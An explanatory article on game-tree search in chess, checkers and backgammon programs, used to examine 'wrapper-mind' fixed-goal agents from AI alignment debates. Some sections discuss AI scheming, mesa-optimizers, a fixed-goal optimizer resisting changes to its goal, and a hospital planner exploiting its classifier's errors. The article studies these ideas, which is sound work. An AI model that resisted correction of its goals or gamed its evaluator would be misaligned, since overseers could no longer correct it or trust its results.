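# Game-tree search as a model for agents with a fixed objective and a world model

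## Fixed-objective agents and the parts of a game-playing program

Chess and Go programs use game-tree search to choose their moves. The program starts from the current position, works out the positions that could follow, then the positions that could follow from those, and plays the move that leads to the best outcome it can find. These branching continuations form the game tree.

Much writing on the risks of artificial intelligence assumes an agent with one fixed aim, a model of how the world responds to its actions, and a search for the actions that best serve the aim. A chess program resembles a small version of that agent, with the board in place of the world. How close the resemblance is depends on what each part of the program does and where that part came from. Programmers once wrote all the parts by hand. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from games against itself how to score positions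 and which moves to look at first, and its successor MuZero also learned the model it uses to look ahead. In both programs, people still wrote the search and decided what counted as a win.

### The wrapper structure

An unusually explicit description of the fixed-aim agent comes from someone who doubted that anyone should expect one. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, complained that writers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want) kept taking the same bundle of assumptions for granted. They concern an AGI, an artificial general intelligence that can work across many fields as humans do:

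1. The system has a single terminal goal, one that it pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else.
2. The goal is a fixed part of the system's structure. Left to themselves, the system's internal workings will never change it.
3. The outermost loop of the system, the process that runs around everything else, optimizes for that goal.
4. This loop chooses which of the system's capabilities to use at any moment, and how to use them.
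5. Control runs one way only. Nothing that happens inside the capabilities can feed back and alter the goal.

A week later, nostalgebraist (2022) named agents of this kind "wrapper-minds" in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*. The "wrapper" is the outermost loop, which encloses the agent's capabilities but supplies none of them. One of the original examples was an AGI whose goal is to make paperclips but which might also play chess very well, perhaps by running an internal routine that optimizes for winning. That routine would explain its good moves, while the wrapper would explain only why it was playing chess, since the goal of making paperclips doesn't specify how to play. The same holds for broader skills such as planning or working out what other people are thinking.

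The preferences must be fixed, but this does not imply that they are consistent with one another. The condition about the outermost loop also covers a system that only behaves as though it had such a loop, so a system could qualify on its behaviour alone, regardless of its internal structure.

Thane Ruthenis defended the concept in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* and, in discussion with readers, defined it more briefly as a general-purpose problem-solving algorithm attached to a static value function. Ruthenis uses "value function" to mean a fixed standard for ranking outcomes. In work on game programs, a value function is an estimate, usually learned, of the future reward from a given position, and reward is the number the environment returns during training or play. Ruthenis's static value function is closer to what game programmers would call the objective.

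The argument depends mostly on the goal being fixed. Humans reason and plan across many fields, but their goals change over the years, often with their approval, whereas an optimizer with a fixed goal would try to prevent the change. nostalgebraist argued that human values have to be open to revision for the same reason that beliefs do, because both are about the world and people keep learning new things about it. For example, a parent who claims to love a child no matter what has probably not considered a machine that turns the child's mind into Napoleon's. An AGI modeled on humans might be unsure about morality and open to persuasion, but a wrapper-mind with the wrong goal could not be persuaded to change it.

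Readers of the follow-up post raised edge cases for the definition. One imagined a paperclip maximizer that has to learn from people what a paperclip is. It would learn that paperclips hold sheets of paper together, and it might start making bigger ones if people began to clip thicker stacks. The definition does not settle whether such a goal counts as fixed, since its content changes even though the instruction stays the same. Another reader, Donald Hobson, observed that a changeable goal does not guarantee anything good. An agent that maximizes paperclips until it sees a walrus in a hat, then switches to maximizing staples, is not a wrapper-mind, but it seems no safer than one.

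### The parts of a game program

A position that many beginners have lost from is enough to introduce the parts. White moves the king's pawn two squares, and Black does the same. White brings the queen out to h5, Black develops a knight to c6, and White puts a bishop on c4. The queen and bishop now both attack f7, a square beside Black's king that only the king defends. If Black ignores the threat, White's queen captures on f7 and gives checkmate, which is known as scholar's mate.

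It is Black's turn. Bringing the other knight to f6 loses at once because the white queen takes on f7, even though the move develops a piece and attacks the queen. Pushing the g-pawn one square also attacks the queen, but it blocks her path to f7 and lets Black play on. A program can use five parts to tell the two moves apart.

The **objective** is what the program's makers want it to achieve. In a board game, this is the final result, scored as a win, draw or loss. The position after the tempting knight move has no score under the objective because the game is not over.

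The **world model** is whatever predicts the result of an action. In a chess program, it is the written rules. The program can use them to work out that the queen may capture on f7 and that Black would then have no legal reply.

An **evaluation function** scores an unfinished position so that the search can stop before the game ends. A crude one counts the pieces on each side. After the knight move the counts are equal, and a slightly more refined function that also gives credit for developed pieces and threats would give the move a fairly high score, even though it is a blunder.

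The **policy** gives each legal move a probability. Black has nearly thirty legal moves here, and most of them don't address the threat to f7. A good policy puts most of the probability on the few that do, so the program can spend less time searching the rest.

The **search** uses the other parts to compare moves. It tries the knight move in the world model, followed by White's replies. It finds checkmate after two plies (a ply is one move by one player) and rejects the knight move because the objective scores that ending as a loss. Then it tries the pawn move. White's queen can retreat to f3 and threaten mate again, but the knight can now block the queen by moving to f6. The search has found no win or loss at that point, so it stops and takes a score from the evaluation function.

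People compare this arrangement to a wrapper-mind because the search is the outermost loop and its objective is fixed. The search calls the other parts, which return predictions and scores. Nothing the program learns about knights and queens can change the rule that checkmate wins.

The comparison is loose in two places, though. First, the search only chooses moves within a single game, and the program never has to decide whether chess is worth playing. In nostalgebraist's example, the chess program would therefore be the routine inside the wrapper, and the wrapper would have to be something else. Second, when the search stops before the end of the game, it picks the move with the best score from the evaluation function, which is only an estimate of whether the move leads to a win. A program that overvalues attacks on the enemy queen will keep making them as long as their bad consequences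 lie beyond its search depth.

### Goal realism and goal reductionism

A chess program's source code contains lines that define a win, but nobody can point to an equivalent in a large neural network, and people disagree about whether there is one to find. Belrose and Pope (2024) name the two positions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Goal realism is the view that goals are fundamental to explaining behaviour, and that a system's actions follow from a goal that exists as a distinct thing inside it. Goal reductionism is the view that talk of goals is only a way to sort behaviour into patterns. On that view, training gives a network many heuristics, each active in certain contexts, and an observer may or may not find it useful to summarise them as a goal.

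The terms come from a dispute about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to behave well while pursuing ulterior motives. One case for expecting scheming is a counting argument. According to *counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), the general form is that if a space holds many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to scheming, the argument is that many different goals could lead a system to scheme and few would lead it to be honest, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning implies that neural networks will memorize their training examples and fail on everything else, but in practice networks generalize. A defender could reply that counting is legitimate for goals but not for behaviours, because goals are deeper. Belrose and Pope include the section on goal realism to block this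 reply. Belrose later called it an "argument in the alternative", meaning that their main case does not depend on it, so a reader can reject goal reductionism and still accept their objection to counting.

Belrose and Pope illustrate the disagreement with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies. Where it lives, small black dots are usually flies, so a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots will make the same movements and eat the same things. Fodor held that natural selection cannot favour one aim over the other, and he counted this against the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope, following Alex Rosenberg, think Fodor was wrong to suppose that the frog has such a precise aim. Selection produced frogs that behave well in the situations they meet, and in their view there is no further fact about which of the two the frog aims at.

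Their other example is closer to a game-playing program because it has an explicit score and a search. A hospital's planning system asks a language model for some number of operation plans, has a classifier estimate how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Belrose and Pope argue that the system's behavior depends as much on which plans the language model tends to write as on its apparent goal of avoiding lawsuits. If the system has a vast number of plans to choose from, they expect it to exploit the classifier's errors rather than plot against litigious patients. For example, it might pick a plan in which the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate.

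Because this is a thought experiment, it can show that an explicit inner score need not be the goal of the whole system, but not how often the two differ. A chess program is also a harder case for the reductionist than the hospital planner. The planner has something like a policy and an evaluation function, but it never works out what would happen if the staff followed a plan. A chess search that tries the bad knight move reaches the checkmate, however highly the evaluation function scored the move.

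Belrose and Pope trace the realist picture to a description by Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, of how some analysts talk about schemers. These analysts describe a model as having a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-achieving engine", so that changing the slot's contents smoothly redirects the engine to the new goal. A chess program partly fits this description. If a programmer makes a draw count as much as a win, the search code needs no other change, and the program will accept a draw as readily as a checkmate wherever it can search to the end of the game. Everywhere else it relies on an evaluation function and a policy made for the old goal, which will mislead it until someone replaces them. Beren Millidge, whom Belrose and Pope quote, gives a general reason to expect such entanglement. A fully swappable goal is inefficient, because the system must carry information useful only for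 goals it does not have and do without shortcuts that suit the goal it does have.

### Assembling a wrapper-mind and getting one from training

nostalgebraist granted one common argument about fixed goals. An agent that already has the wrapper structure will resist influences that would change its goal. That explains why the structure would last, and says nothing about how it would come to exist. Hence the question at the centre of the post: has natural selection ever produced the wrapper structure, or has gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers in small steps to improve its performance?

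*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a set of options for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on how it works internally, not on its effects. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search. The person who designed it was the optimizer. Gradient descent is also an optimizer, since it searches for good networks. If it finds a network that itself runs a search, that network is called a "mesa-optimizer". The network's objective is whatever worked in training, which may differ from what the programmers intended.

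On this account, humans are mesa-optimizers that evolution produced, which partly answers nostalgebraist's question. Natural selection did produce a creature that searches through plans, but not one whose searches all serve a single fixed goal. Ruthenis agrees that humans are not wrapper-minds, but holds that any single run of human problem-solving works much like a wrapper-mind's. In the discussion of nostalgebraist's second post, Alex Turner wrote that nobody had yet observed gradient descent produce a unitary optimizer with a goal that is active in every context.

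In the same discussion, a commenter called lc sketched a way to build this structure on purpose with a program of a few lines. The program queries an oracle for the computer command that would lead to the most paperclips, runs that command, and repeats forever. Pope agreed that this would make a competent wrapper agent if the oracle could already work out how to pursue any goal. But he had doubts about the oracle. He expects a system trained to pursue many goals to end up with many goals, and one trained on a single goal in a complex environment to acquire a range of shallow substitutes for that goal. In both cases, the programmer can't easily remove the goals and keep the skill.

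Two claims about wrapper-minds need different evidence. The first is that people could build such an agent by writing the loop, fixing the goal, and filling in the rest with learned parts. The second is that training would produce the same structure in a network whose makers put in no loop and no goal. Chess, Go and shogi programs of the AlphaZero type bear directly on the first claim because, as Hubinger and colleagues say, they consist of a hard-coded tree search with learned heuristics. They are weaker evidence about the second, and may even be misleading. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a built-in search reduces whatever benefit a network would get from learning to search for itself.

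Ruthenis holds that training does push in this direction, at least when the environments are diverse enough. A reply to *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* objects that this conflates an agent's structure with its goal. A clever wrapper-mind that cared about some correlate of the reward could do as well in training as one that cared about the reward itself, so training could not distinguish between them.

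## Minimax search and the evaluation function

Chess programs have always relied on a correlate of winning, because the win itself usually lies too many moves ahead to find. The mathematician Claude Shannon described this approach in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), before any computer could play the game. He started from a result in game theory. Because chess has no element of chance and both players see the whole board, every position has one of three values: +1 if White can force a win, 0 if each side can force at least a draw, and −1 if Black can force a win. A function that returned these values would make perfect play easy. A machine playing White would score every position it could move to and pick the highest.

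Some games have an exact evaluation function. In Nim, players take matches from piles. A position can be evaluated by writing the number of matches in each pile in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move loses against correct play. For example, piles of one, two and three matches are 01, 10 and 11, which puts two ones in each column, so that position is lost. Westinghouse exhibited a machine at the New York World's Fair, and it played Nim perfectly. Such a machine only has to look one move ahead, because its evaluation function gives the result of the game under correct play.

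Nobody knows a function like this for chess. In principle a machine could do without one by following every line of play to its end and working backward. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about thirty legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of forty moves a side gives about 10^120. At a million lines per second, a machine would need around 10^106 years to choose its first move. (Shannon gave a looser bound of "over 10^90 years".) A table listing the right move for every position would need about 10^43 entries.

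Shannon's way out was to stop the search early and score the unfinished positions with an approximate function. His example was a weighted sum:

f(P) = Σ wᵢ(nᵢ − nᵢ′)

Here nᵢ and nᵢ′ are the amounts of feature i that White and Black have, and wᵢ is the weight given to that feature. A king has a weight of 200, a queen 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1. Doubled, backward and isolated pawns are weaknesses, so each has a weight of −0.5, and each available legal move has a weight of 0.1. Shannon called these last two weights rough estimates and left room for more terms. The piece values come from chess players' experience, and he warned that such principles are only statistically valid, since almost any of them will fail in some position. He accounted for checkmate by giving the king a value larger than all the other terms combined.

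The approximate function returns a nearly continuous range of scores, while the exact one returns only three. Shannon thought the wider range was right for players who make mistakes. A position with an extra queen and one with an extra pawn may both be theoretically won, but the first is far easier to win in practice. Two players with unlimited intellect would not need this distinction, because they would know the result from the starting position and either agree to a draw or have one side resign.

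Alan Turing was working on the same problem. In 1948 he and his friend David Champernowne wrote instructions for a chess program, according to ChessBase's *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*. They wanted it to produce a passably good legal move after two or three minutes of calculation. No machine could run the instructions, so Turing executed them by hand in 1952, according to History of Information's *Turing Plays the First Programmed Chess Game on Paper*. He used them in two games.

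### The minimax recursion

A score for unfinished positions does not by itself say how to choose a move, because the opponent also gets to choose. Minimax handles this by assuming that White will always move to the highest-scoring position available and Black to the lowest. Write V(P, d) for the value of position P when the program searches d plies ahead. Then:

- If the game is over at P, V(P, d) is the result.
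- Otherwise, if d = 0, V(P, d) is the evaluation f(P).
- Otherwise, if it is White's turn, V(P, d) is the largest value of V(P′, d − 1) among the positions P′ that White can move to.
- Otherwise it is Black's turn, and V(P, d) is the smallest such value.

The program scores a win higher than any value f can return, so that no amount of material outweighs checkmate.

Suppose White has two moves. In move A, White's queen takes a pawn. Black can then take the queen, which leaves White eight points down on Shannon's scale, or fail to notice that the queen can be taken, which leaves White a pawn up. Move B captures nothing. One reply keeps the game level, and the other lets White improve slightly.

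| White's move | Score just after the move | Scores after Black's replies | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: queen takes pawn | +1 | −8 or +1 | −8 |
| B: quiet move | 0 | 0 or +0.5 | 0 |

A program that scores only the position after its own move plays A, while one that uses the same evaluation function but searches one ply further plays B. Black might miss the queen, in which case A would have been better. Minimax does not account for that possibility, and it also assumes that Black judges positions by White's evaluation function, including its errors.

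### Alpha-beta pruning

Minimax as stated examines every line down to the chosen depth. Shannon calculated that searching three moves for each side would require about a billion evaluations. At one microsecond each, which he called very optimistic, the machine would need more than sixteen minutes per move. By contrast, Shannon cites an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a human master considered 44 positions in all when choosing a move.

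Much of this search is unnecessary. Suppose the program searches move B first and finds that it is worth 0. It then searches A, and the first reply it tries is the capture of the queen, for −8. Black can now hold White to −8 or worse after A, so A is inferior to B whatever the other reply is worth, and the program skips that reply. This method is called alpha-beta pruning, after the two bounds the search maintains: alpha, the score White is already sure of, and beta, the score to which Black can already limit White.

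The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it starts with A, it has to look at all four replies, because knowing that A is worth −8 doesn't let it skip any reply to B. Starting with B also saves nothing if the program then tries the harmless reply to A before the capture.

Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives the best case, which Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore had proved. If every position has W moves, the search goes D plies deep, and the program always tries the best move first, the number of final positions it must examine is

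W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round D/2 up and down. The small tree above has W = 2 and D = 2, which gives three, the number of replies the program looked at. Chess has about 35 moves per position. At four plies a full search reaches 35^4 = 1,500,625 final positions, while the best case is 35^2 + 35^2 − 1 = 2,449. At eight plies the best case is about three million, only twice what the full search spends on four. With good move ordering, then, alpha-beta can nearly double the depth for the same work.

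Rough guesses about which move is best work well for ordering moves. Programs try captures early because captures often refute bad moves, and they do the same with moves that refuted other lines. *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*, a textbook-style treatment of Knuth and Moore's result, says that real chess programs achieve almost perfect ordering. These rules partly act as a policy, but they affect only how long the search takes, because alpha-beta returns the same value for the position as full minimax to the same depth.

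Shannon proposed a riskier way to reduce the work. He called a program that searches every line of play to a fixed depth "type A", and suggested a "type B" program that would discard unpromising moves and follow forcing ones further. He recognized that it might discard a good move that looks bad, such as a sacrifice. Marsland reports that such selection was still error-prone in the 1980s, although the reduction in search was attractive.

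### Quiescence search and the horizon effect

When a search stops before the end of the game, the accuracy of its score depends on where it stops. In the middle of a queen exchange, for example, one side is a queen ahead for a single ply, and an evaluation function that counts pieces at that point returns a score that is wrong by nine points.

Shannon's remedy was to evaluate only "quiescent" positions. Under his rough test, a position was unstable if a piece was attacked by a less valuable one, if a piece had more attackers than defenders, or if there was a check. The program would extend each line until it reached a quiescent position, up to a limit of about ten moves. Turing's program had a similar rule, and he called such positions "dead". Later programs run a separate quiescence search at the end of the ordinary search, typically following captures and perhaps some checks and pawn promotions.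 With a quiescence search, even a one-ply program would reject move A, because it would continue through the capture of the queen before scoring the position.

This helps a great deal, but the program now searches by two sets of rules, and under the second it can miss events that it would detect under the first. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named the resulting failure the horizon effect. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) traces it to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rules for ending the search. His thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), works through the cases.

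In the best known of them, Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop. The program searches three plies and then runs a quiescence search that considers only captures. If the bishop retreats, Black pushes another pawn and traps it, so the search correctly finds that the retreat loses the bishop. The program then tries pushing a pawn of its own to attack a black knight. Black takes that pawn, the bishop retreats, and the three plies are used up. Black can still trap the bishop, but the trapping move is a pawn push, so the quiescence search never considers it. The program scores the bishop as saved with the loss of only one pawn. On its next turn the threat remains, and the program looks for something else to give away. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning a comfortable lead into a hopeless position.

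A deeper search postpones the problem but does not remove it. Marsland gives a position in which Black cannot save the queen but can delay its capture by putting pawns in the way, one after another. Even an eight-ply search may score this as losing four pawns and saving the queen. One early patch was to search the program's chosen line two plies further. Berliner noted that this exposes a threat that takes one move to carry out, but not one that takes two.

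The program can also grab a benefit too early. In one of Berliner's endgames, White has a pawn close to promotion. A slow bishop manoeuvre would force the pawn through to become a queen, but a three-ply search doesn't reach the end of it. The search does find that pushing the pawn at once forces Black to give up a knight for it. The program takes the knight and then has to deliver checkmate with a bishop and a knight, which is very difficult even though the piece count looks excellent.

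For a program of this kind, Berliner wrote, "reality exists in terms of the output of the static evaluation function". Search makes this worse because it selects the best-scoring of thousands of lines, and a line can score best because it is good or because the evaluation function overrates its final position. The hospital planner in Belrose and Pope's thought experiment has the same weakness when it picks the plan that best fools its classifier. A chess program has some protection that the planner lacks, because its search also picks the opponent's replies, and these avoid overrated positions where possible. The delaying moves work because no reply within the search depth exposes the error.

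### When deeper search makes play worse

Around 1980, Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found that searching deeper does not lead to better decisions in every game. In *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980), Nau proved that in an infinite class of games, deeper minimax search makes decisions more and more random, as long as the search doesn't reach the end of the game.

Nau's games have no draws, so every position is a forced win for one player or the other. Wherever the choice of move matters, the player has exactly m correct moves and n incorrect ones, so a random move is correct with probability m/(m + n). The evaluation function's errors at different positions are statistically independent. Nau proved that, for almost every pattern of errors and all but finitely many values of m and n, a minimax player's chance of choosing correctly also approaches m/(m + n) as search depth increases. This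 happens because the values passed up the tree become more alike, until all the available moves tend to receive the same value and the program has no basis for choosing among them.

Passing values upward can add error. Suppose White can move to two positions, both lost, and the evaluation function wrongly scores each one as won 10% of the time, independently. White takes the higher score, so a single error makes the current position look won, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. When Black is to move, Black takes the lower score, so a single error can make a position that is won for White look lost.

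To test whether the pathology was due only to the regular tree and the uniform errors, Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, studied a game with an ordinary evaluation function. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had invented the game to study the efficiency of search. The board is a grid whose squares each hold a 1 or a 0 at random. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, the other does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square remains. If it holds a 1, the player who moved last wins. With two choices per move, both sides have a reasonable chance when about 38% of the squares hold a 1.

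The obvious evaluation function counts the remaining 1s. It becomes much more accurate as the board shrinks, which should favor deep search. Deeper search tended to help when seven moves or fewer remained. As games got longer, it more often lowered the chance of choosing a correct move, unless the search came within one move of the end.

Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau note in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* that chess and checkers programs that searched deeper have almost always played better. They still argue that any game both sides can win should have some regions where deeper search leads to worse play, and they modify minimax to detect these regions and stop early. Nau suspected that most games have this pathological tendency but that other factors usually outweigh it.

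Researchers have proposed different candidates for those factors. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* points to the assumption that every win and loss occurs at the same depth. Real games can end early, and if each position in a pathological tree has a high enough chance of ending the game, the pathology disappears. Chess has many early endings. For example, scholar's mate takes four moves, and the shortest possible checkmate takes two. When the search reaches one of these endings, it gets an exact value instead of an estimate.

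*Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) attributes the pathology to the way the mathematical models represented error. Its model gives positions real-valued scores instead of wins and losses, and treating the evaluation error suitably is then enough to remove the pathology. That fits Shannon's observation that winning positions come in degrees. Chess also violates the assumption of independent errors. The two halves of a board in Pearl's game are unrelated, but two chess positions a move apart share nearly all their pieces. An evaluation function that overrates one will probably overrate the other by a similar amount, so the comparison between them can still be correct.

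These explanations for the success of deep search are compatible. According to the first, search works because it finds real game results. The others explain how it can work even when every score it uses is an estimate.

### The objective and its proxy

Both happen in chess. In the example with the queen and the pawn, the −8 that ruled out move A came from the evaluation function, since the search had not reached the end of a game. The program replaced an estimate of one position with an estimate of a later one, which was more reliable because the exchange was over. Most search in the middle of a game works this way, making the proxy more accurate without consulting the objective.

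When a line reaches checkmate, as in the scholar's mate, the search uses the result instead of an estimate. Shannon remarked that his machine would readily sacrifice a queen to give checkmate, provided the whole combination fell within its computing limits. The formula counts the sacrifice as a loss of nine points of material, but the search chooses it because it leads to a position that the objective scores as a win. If the combination were two plies longer than the search, the machine would keep its queen because the search would not reach the checkmate.

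So the objective alone doesn't determine how a program plays. Shannon noted that changing the coefficients would change its style. Large values for positional weaknesses would produce a positional player, and more intensive searching of forced lines would produce a combination player. Both would aim for checkmate, but they might choose different moves in a position where neither could search to the end of the game. Their moves would serve that objective only to the extent that their evaluation functions agreed with it. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, also had a fixed objective and a separate, approximate score. When the score is learned, people disagree about whether to describe the program as pursuing the objective or the score.

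Search corrects the evaluation function's errors only for the current move. It leaves the function unchanged, so the program will make the same mistake in the next game. Shannon considered this the chief weakness of the design. He suggested a higher-level program that would vary the function's terms and coefficients based on the results of past games and keep the values that won most often, though he thought the methods available at the time were not very practical.

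## Evaluation functions, from Deep Blue's hand-set features to neural networks

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used an evaluation function that people had mostly written and tuned by hand. Its builders made little use of Shannon's idea that a program could adjust its own weights. Other programmers had been working on learned evaluation since the 1950s, and Stockfish, a leading chess program today, no longer contains a handwritten evaluation function.

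### Deep Blue

In *Deep Blue* (2002), Campbell, Hoane and Hsu describe the chess machine they designed. An earlier version lost to Kasparov 4 to 2 in 1996. The team designed a new chip for the rematch, which Deep Blue won 3½ to 2½.

For the rematch, Deep Blue had 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips. One processor searched the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to the other processors, which searched a few plies more and passed their positions to the chips. Each chip could search at least two million positions a second. In the longer searches of the match, the whole machine averaged 126 million positions a second, compared with the one million that Shannon had called very optimistic.

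Deep Blue searched ordinary lines about 12 plies deep, but forcing lines could reach about 40, because it searched further wherever one move was clearly better than the alternatives. These extensions reduced the horizon effect, since a few forcing moves were no longer enough to push a threat beyond the search depth.

At the end of each line, a chip scored the position by adding up the values of the patterns it recognized. This was Shannon's weighted sum on a much larger scale, with about 6,400 patterns in the 1996 chip and about 8,000 in the 1997 one. Some patterns were as simple as a knight on a particular square, while others involved pinned pieces, trapped pieces or the shelter around a king. The chip first computed a quick score from the pieces and their squares, and it skipped the slower part of the calculation if that score was already so high or low that the details couldn't affect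 the choice of move.

King safety shows how one feature can change a decision. An exposed king is in far more danger while the enemy queen is on the board, so Deep Blue scaled its king-safety values according to the pieces that remained. Suppose White is a pawn ahead but has lost the pawns in front of the king. In this invented example, the missing shelter lowers White's score by 0.6 of a pawn with the queens on the board and by 0.15 without them. White's score is then 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 before a queen exchange and 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 after it, so the search will choose the exchange if nothing else changes. Without this penalty, both lines would score 1 and the search would not favor either.

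People set most of these values by hand, but Campbell and colleagues describe two uses of automated analysis. In the first, a program raised and lowered the weights of selected features to find those that would not settle on a stable value, and the designers then examined these features themselves. The second was comparison training, which their IBM colleague Gerald Tesauro had published in 1989. This method compares the score after a grandmaster's move with the scores after the alternatives in the same position. If an alternative scores higher, the method adjusts the weights to favor the grandmaster's move. Comparison training on the king-safety features indicated that their weights were too low, and Deep Blue played the 1997 match with the adjusted weights.

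Deep Blue also drew on records of human play. Grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions. Outside the book, the program used a database of 700,000 games to give bonuses to moves that strong players had chosen with good results. For endgames, it had tables giving the exact result of every position with five or fewer pieces and of some with six. The tables are Shannon's perfect evaluation function for those positions. They hardly mattered against Kasparov, since only one game of the 1997 match came close to an endgame that required them.

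Learning played a small part in Deep Blue. People supplied the rules, the definition of a win, the search, the features and nearly all the weights. Automated methods adjusted only the weights of certain features.

### Samuel's checkers program

Nearly forty years before the rematch, Arthur Samuel, another IBM researcher, wrote a checkers program that set most of its own weights. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reports that a computer could learn to play better than its programmer in eight or ten hours of machine time. The program chose its moves by minimax, usually looking at least three plies ahead and further when captures were possible.

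Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In the simpler one, rote learning, the program saved positions from its games together with the scores that search had given them. If it met a saved position three plies ahead in a later game, and the saved score already reflected three plies of search, the program in effect looked six plies ahead while searching only three. It could save the new score too, so the depth built up over many games. After storing about 53,000 positions, the program played the opening very well and recognized most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel estimated that the middle game would need at least twenty times as many positions.

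Rote learning also exposed a gap in the objective. Two kings against one is usually a win in checkers. Once the program had stored all these positions as wins, every move seemed equally good, and nothing made it finish the game. Samuel fixed this by shrinking a score slightly each time the search passed it back one ply, so the program chose quicker wins and slower losses. Several earlier attempts at learning had failed because they lacked this "sense of direction", which he had to write in himself.

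The more ambitious kind of learning adjusted the evaluation function, a weighted sum of 16 terms that the program selected from a list of 38. Two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other. Alpha changed its weights after each move, while Beta kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied its weights. After three losses, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, in case small adjustments had left Alpha stuck.

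Alpha adjusted the weights by comparing the score it had given a position with the score that search gave the position it faced one move later. If the later score was higher, the earlier score was probably too low, so Alpha shifted weight toward the terms that had raised the earlier score. It did the opposite if the later score was lower. The comparison works because a score obtained by search depends less on the details of the evaluation function than a score obtained without search.

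But both scores come from the same function, and Samuel noticed that the program could make them match perfectly by keeping only terms unrelated to good play, such as the number of squares on the board. He prevented this by adding a term for piece advantage, with a sign and weight that the program couldn't change. He called the choice of sign "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". If he had reversed it, the program would have learned to play give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

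In checkers, a player who cannot move loses. Samuel's program tested for this separately, outside the weighted sum, and this test represented the real objective, which the piece count did not. Reversing the piece term would have left the test unchanged, but the program would have pursued the opposite result in every position where search could not reach the end of the game. Samuel had fixed both the test and the piece term, which together directed the program toward winning, so learning could not change either.

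The program learned quickly but erratically. In the first series of 28 training games, at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed. The program played extremely poorly at first but became what people described as "a better-than-average player". After Samuel made the procedure more stable, Alpha won 18 games of a second series, lost four and drew six, but it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner. A later version replaced the weighted sum with what he called signature tables. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported much stronger play but wrote that the program still could not outplay masters.

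### TD-Gammon and temporal-difference learning

Sutton (1988) called Samuel's program the earliest and best-known use of a temporal-difference method. These methods learn from the difference between successive predictions, adjusting each prediction toward the next one instead of waiting for the end of the game.

Deep search is impractical in backgammon because the dice can fall in 21 ways and each roll allows about 20 legal moves, so the tree grows by a factor of several hundred with each ply. A backgammon program therefore has to rely mainly on its evaluation of the current choices. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned this evaluation by playing against itself.

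The network takes a position and estimates the chances of four results: a normal win for White, a normal win for Black, and a "gammon" for either side, which counts double. For a single output, the change to the network's weights after each move is

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ,

with the sum running over k from 1 to t. Yₜ is the network's estimate for position t. The learning rate α is a small number that controls the size of the change. The gradient ∇Yₖ measures how much each weight affected the estimate for position k. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. At λ = 0 only the latest estimate is corrected, while at λ = 1 the correction reaches all the way back at full strength. After the last position of a game, the actual result z takes the place of Yₜ₊₁.

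As an example of the arithmetic, suppose one weight in a simplified evaluator adds to White's estimated chance of winning whenever a Black checker is on the bar, meaning White has hit it and Black must bring it back into play. The evaluator is a weighted sum, so the gradient for this weight is 1 when a Black checker is on the bar and 0 otherwise. Let α be 0.1 and λ be 0.7. White wins immediately after the third position, so z = 1.

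| Position | White's estimated chance | Gradient | Next estimate or result | Change to the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.1 × 0 × 1 = 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.1 × 0.10 × (1 + 0.7) = 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 (White wins) | 0.1 × 0.40 × (0.7 + 0.49) = 0.0476 |

The 0.017 comes entirely from one estimate being higher than the one before. The larger change comes from the game's result, and it affects this weight even though the feature had disappeared by then. Over many games, the results correct the estimates for final positions, and those estimates correct the ones for earlier positions. This is also why TD-Gammon didn't need Samuel's fixed piece term. If a network gave every position the same score, its estimates would be consistent within each game but would repeatedly fail to match the results.

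Training began with random weights, so the network played badly at first, and games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit the opponent's checkers and to avoid leaving its own exposed. After 200,000 games, a network given only the checkers' positions matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which he had trained on expert games with hand-designed features. When he also gave the new network those features, it played better than all previous backgammon programs.

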